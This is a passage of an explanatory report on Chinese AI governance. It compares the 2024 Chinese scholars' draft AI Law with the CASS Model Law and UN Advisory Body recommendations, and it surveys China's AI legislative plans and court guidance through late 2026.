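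The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is President Xi's clearest play* presents it instead as a parallel structure outside Western influence, and notes that no Western country signed. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), from CISS, a Tsinghua University research centre, describes the same facts more favourably, as giving the Global South a stronger voice. Both descriptions can be true. Competition with the UN would become serious if the organisation began to write standards or rules for its members, because a small government that gets training and equipment through the organisation might well adopt its rules too.

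The UN still does better than the new organisation on Zhang's 2023 test, the chance of winning consensus. The UN has 193 member countries, while the new organisation started with 29. But the United States has opposed all multilateral AI governance at the UN, as CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* points out, and this reduces the UN's advantage. Neither forum currently offers the agreement between China, the United States and Europe that Zhang wanted to start from.

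Zhang is not known to have commented on the organisation. The nearest clue to her view is *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a late 2025 report from the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing. In it, Zeng, Wang and colleagues proposed a global system centred on the UN. They also cited China's plan for the new organisation in their survey of existing efforts, apparently seeing no contradiction. Zhang is listed as a contributor, as are at least three other former members of the Advisory Body besides Zeng. The list includes people who only sent comments, so her name there doesn't show that she agreed with everything in the report.

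Zeng had argued for combining the two in October 2025, saying in CGTN's *Expert* (2025) that "we cannot expect one platform to solve all problems" and that the UN should inspire other organisations to contribute. Zhang's phrase from 2024 is compatible with this, because an organisation can be the most important without being the only one.

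## The Chinese scholars' draft AI Law compared with the UN reports

On 16 March 2024, three days after the Advisory Body finished its meeting in Geneva, seven Chinese experts met in Beijing to present a complete draft AI law for China. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) has 96 articles in nine chapters. Each expert came from a different institution. Six were university academics, and the seventh, Cheng Ying, was an engineer at a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, one of the two ministries Zhang advises.

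Chinese scholars usually write two or three such proposals before an important law passes, according to the Global Times, and all seven authors had worked on legislation before. AGORA, a database of AI rules, lists their text as an unenacted proposal in its entry *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024). But the text is easy to mistake for a government bill. Georgetown University's English translation introduces it as "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law", which may explain the misleading wording in TIME's profile of Zhang.

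### How the law would work

The longest chapter promotes the AI industry. It would offer small companies public computing power, open up government data, and give tax credits to companies running key projects. Article 24 would let developers train models on copyrighted work without permission or payment, as long as the new use differs from the original one and does not unreasonably harm the owner. Developers would have to name the source.

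The next chapter protects users. People significantly affected by an AI system could ask for an explanation, reject a decision the system made alone, and have it made again with a human involved. Employers could not dismiss workers solely on an AI system's judgement. Users could sue a company that refused their request.

All developers and providers would have to assess risks before release and report major incidents. Stricter duties would apply to critical AI, which Article 50 defines as AI in critical infrastructure, AI with a significant effect on people's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models (large general models on which developers build other products) above a certain scale. Companies behind critical AI would have to name a person responsible for safety, prepare an emergency plan and repeat the risk assessment at least once a year. If critical AI caused harm, the provider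 would have to prove that it was not at fault. Fines for serious violations could reach 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover.

The exemptions could weaken these provisions considerably. Article 95 excludes "free and open-source AI", and many of China's strongest models, including DeepSeek's, are free to download. The draft does not specify whether the exemption applies to a company that gives a model away but also sells access to it. If it does, the stricter duties would not apply to some of the models that the scale threshold was meant to cover.

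### The rival Model Law

In August 2023, seven months before the scholars' draft, a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published its own proposal, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Zhang is not an author of the Model Law, which differs from the scholars' draft on when a company needs the state's permission.

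Under the Model Law, a new National AI Office would keep a "negative list" of risky AI. Companies would need a permit to develop or offer anything on the list, and the office would normally have 45 days to decide. Only organisations established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge, could apply.

Zhang's group dropped the general permit. Once the authorities identified a system as critical, its provider would have seven working days to register. Existing government departments would supervise AI in their own fields, and a national mechanism would coordinate them. The co-author Xu Xiaoben told the Global Times that foreign companies would face no duties beyond current investment rules.

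Wang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, see this as a shift from precaution to a more flexible system that puts less burden on innovators at the start. At least four of the paper's five authors are also listed on a later version of the Model Law, so they had little reason to favor its rival. But this flexibility means a dangerous AI system could be in wide use before anyone classified it as critical, and until then the only check would be the company's own assessment. The Model Law avoids that problem for anything on its negative list, though a long list would slow down a lot of harmless work. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, kept the list in June 2025 and added whistleblower protection.

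### The international chapter

The Model Law deals with international cooperation in a single article. The scholars' draft has four.

Article 78 commits China to help make international rules and standards and to work for an "open, fair, and effective" global mechanism for governing AI. It adds that China "fulfills its responsibility as a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council". This is a statement of policy that a court could hardly enforce. The reference to the Security Council is interesting because China has a veto there, whereas it has one vote, like every other member, in the General Assembly, which later created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.

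Article 79 allows China to take "corresponding countermeasures" if another country discriminates against Chinese people or organisations in developing, providing or using AI. The article does not define discrimination, list the measures China could take or name who would decide.

**Article 80** provides for foreign aid to close the "intelligence divide", the draft's term for the AI divide, and to help developing countries improve their capacity to govern AI. The aid could be money, technology, materials, training or management, but the article doesn't set an amount.

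**Article 81** covers cooperation between police forces and courts, especially against terrorists and international crime groups that use AI.

### Where the draft and the UN reports agree

Article 80 has the same aim as the capacity development network and global fund in the Advisory Body's final report. But the UN would have pooled money and equipment from many donors, while under Article 80 China would give aid itself and could choose who received it. A poor country would have more say in a common fund than in a bilateral gift, though it might not care much where its computing time came from. China has since worked both through the UN and on its own. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI capacity building with the support of more than 140 countries, as Wang and colleagues note. The training places China announced in Shanghai in 2026 are closer to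 the direct aid in Article 80.

The interim report listed risk classification among the first tasks for a global institution. Article 61 of the draft law would grade AI within China by its importance to the economy and society and by the harm it could cause. Article 50 adds the scale threshold for foundation models, based on computing power, number of parameters and extent of use. It gives no figures, whereas the EU's AI Act and the American executive order of 2023 both set numerical thresholds for computing power. Leaving out figures would let regulators update the threshold easily, but companies could not tell in advance whether they would cross it.

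Article 77 of the draft comes closest to addressing the fear of AI that people cannot control. It would require developers of general AI to use "value alignment", meaning methods that make a system act in line with human values, and to report regular safety assessments to the authorities. The draft defines general AI as AI with broad cognitive abilities that people can apply in many fields. Today's leading chatbots arguably fit that definition, so the duties would cover them as well as any future superintelligence. The Advisory Body wanted its scientific panel to watch for such dangers but put no duty on developers. Neither text explains how to check that a system's values are the right ones.

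### Where they differ

The Advisory Body based its principles on the UN Charter and human rights law, but the draft's international chapter does not mention human rights. Elsewhere the draft gives individuals quite specific rights, and a Chinese user who could demand an explanation in court would have a more concrete protection than a UN principle. But those rights apply mostly against companies. Human rights law mainly limits what governments may do to people, and the draft offers less protection against the state. Article 69 tells state bodies to treat AI output only as a reference when they make administrative decisions. If a state body breaks the law, Article 84 leaves it to the body's superiors or the AI authorities to correct it.

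The two also differ on AI that crosses borders. The Advisory Body wanted governments to compare their rules and make them compatible. Article 2 of the draft would apply Chinese law to activities abroad that may affect China's security, public interest or citizens. The EU's AI Act also reaches beyond the EU's borders. A company subject to several such laws would face the problem of conflicting rules that the Advisory Body wanted to solve.

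The draft law's countermeasures, which would let China judge for itself whether another country had treated it unfairly, have no equivalent in the UN recommendations. But the Advisory Body proposed no institution that could settle such a dispute, so its plan would give a government under restrictions little except a chance to complain at the policy dialogue.

Article 95 of the draft leaves rules on military AI to the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. The UN's seven recommendations do not cover military AI either. Article 95 need not conflict with Zhang's support for regulating military AI or with the Advisory Body's call for a treaty on autonomous weapons. China's data and cybersecurity laws also leave military matters to the Commission, and a country can sign a weapons treaty whatever its civilian AI law covers.

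### The draft and Zhang's own statements

The draft includes both measures that Zhang had named as common ground with the United States, watermarks and prior assessments. Article 48 would require invisible marks in the output of AI products and services, plus visible ones where the public might otherwise be misled, and would ban removing either. Article 42 would require companies to check for bias, effects on the public and individuals, ethics review and adequate safeguards before release. They could do the assessments themselves but would have to keep the reports for three years. China's 2023 rules on generative AI had required security assessments only for services able to influence public opinion, so Article 42 would extend the duty to the whole industry.

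Article 79 seems to respond to the American chip controls that Zhang had criticised. China could probably invoke it against them, but would gain little because its 2020 Export Control Law already allows it to respond when other countries abuse export controls. Article 15 relates more closely to her prediction that the controls would push China to develop its own technology. It requires "secure and trustworthy" hardware and software in computing centres to protect the supply chain, and Article 18 promotes technology that China can control independently.

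Article 3 requires a "people-centred" approach to AI and lists personal freedom and dignity, the well-being of the people, and the public interest. Zhang said in 2025 that the Chinese idea of people-centred AI differed in essence from the foreign one, but her own draft does not show how. Its list would be consistent with the UN reports. If there is a difference, it would appear when an individual's freedom conflicted with the public interest, but Article 3 does not rank these values.

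The draft is harder to reconcile with what Zhang said in Shanghai in July 2024, four months after it came out. She criticised risk-based governance, yet Article 61 grades AI partly by potential harm, and Article 41 requires companies to match their precautions to the size and probability of the risk. The draft is less detailed than the EU's AI Act, which has four levels of risk and bans some uses. Cheng told the Global Times that the Chinese text regulates only key AI closely. These are differences of degree, so Zhang's contrast between a European approach based on risk and a Chinese one based on values seems overstated.

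Zhang told the same newspaper that the draft showed "China's proposition and wisdom in AI governance at the international level" and gave direction to future legislation. This and her later description of a Chinese AI law as a "calling card" suggest that she meant foreigners to read the draft. But seven scholars cannot speak for China, and the Model Law had already offered a different Chinese approach.

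### Did one text influence the other?

The draft came out between the two UN reports, so influence could have run in both directions. But most of the shared ideas are older than the Advisory Body. Several appear in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which the Chinese government launched about a week before Guterres announced the body's members.

| Scholars' draft | Earlier Chinese text with a similar provision |
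|---|---|
| People-centred AI (Article 3) | Model Law, August 2023; Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 |
| Marks on AI content (Article 48) | Rules on deepfakes, in force since January 2023 |
| Grading by importance and harm (Article 61) | Data Security Law, 2021; Model Law |
| Help in making international rules (Article 78) | Model Law; Global AI Governance Initiative |
| Countermeasures (Article 79) | Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law, 2021 |
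| Aid to close the AI divide (Article 80) | Global AI Governance Initiative |

Article 61 is an especially close match, applying nearly the same test to AI that the Data Security Law applies to data. Article 80 mentions the same two gaps as the Initiative, in AI itself and in the capacity to govern it. A Chinese lawyer could have written both articles without knowing about the Advisory Body.

The draft and the UN reports do not share their more unusual proposals. The draft's international chapter contains no scientific panel, standards exchange or common framework for training data, and the Advisory Body did not recommend AI insurance, a copyright exception or a presumption of fault for critical AI. Because these proposals are unusual, finding them in both places would have suggested that Zhang was carrying ideas between Beijing and New York.

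The reference to the UN in Article 78 is the most likely trace of her UN work. The Model Law's article on cooperation does not mention the UN, and Zhang already preferred to work through it. Her appointment might also explain why the draft has an international chapter. But China's government was promoting the UN's role anyway, and any of the other six authors could have proposed the reference. The published text does not show who wrote which article.

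There is even less evidence that the draft shaped the final report. The interim report had already called for sharing talent, data and computing power, and members from poorer countries had their own reasons to ask for help.

### Chinese AI legislation in late 2026

China still has no national AI law. Wang and colleagues record that the State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024. The legal guide publisher Chambers says China later turned from a single comprehensive law to legislation for AI's "healthy development". MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025) reports that Shi Jianzhong, a vice president of Zhang's university, called for progress on such legislation in December 2025.

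The plans published on 11 May 2026 differ slightly. According to Legal Daily, the State Council wants to speed up "comprehensive" legislation on AI's healthy development. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most national laws, asked for research and drafting and will consider a bill only when circumstances allow. MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026) reports that the committee's chairman, Zhao Leji, promised in March to step up research on the subject.

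Some Chinese scholars think caution is right. In interview excerpts published as *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (China Daily, 2026), two of them argue that industries carry very different risks and that a law for all of them tends to be too general. They say China should therefore regulate one sector at a time, learn from courts and local experiments, and pass a national law later. Lawmakers are already doing some of this. A revision of the road traffic law that they considered in August has a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

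The weakness of this approach is that many existing rules rank below a law. A lawyer quoted by the Procuratorial Daily explained that courts can use the 2023 rules on generative AI to judge whether a company took enough care, but not as the direct basis for deciding a copyright dispute. An exception as broad as Article 24 of the scholars' draft would need a firmer legal basis.

Meanwhile, the Supreme People's Court filled some gaps on 7 September 2026 by issuing 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes. According to Beijing News, AI providers need not check every output in advance under the guidance, but should act once a rights holder notifies them of an infringement. Developers who share code free of charge and openly explain its risks may escape liability. Articles 87 and 90 of the scholars' draft contain similar ideas. But China's Civil Code already had a notice rule for internet companies,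 so the judges did not need the draft to arrive at their own notice rule.

Academics are still competing to shape the eventual law, and Zhang's draft is now one of at least three. According to Caixin, Zhejiang University published its own expert proposal in October 2026, which tries to reduce duplicate compliance work and the burden on small companies.

On 3 November an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation, Caixin reported. The agency's spokesman had made much the same promise in July. On 6 November the Standing Committee ratified the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists the laws the committee adopted that day, and none of them is on AI. The committee usually reads a bill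 three times before voting, so a national AI law is unlikely until well into 2027.
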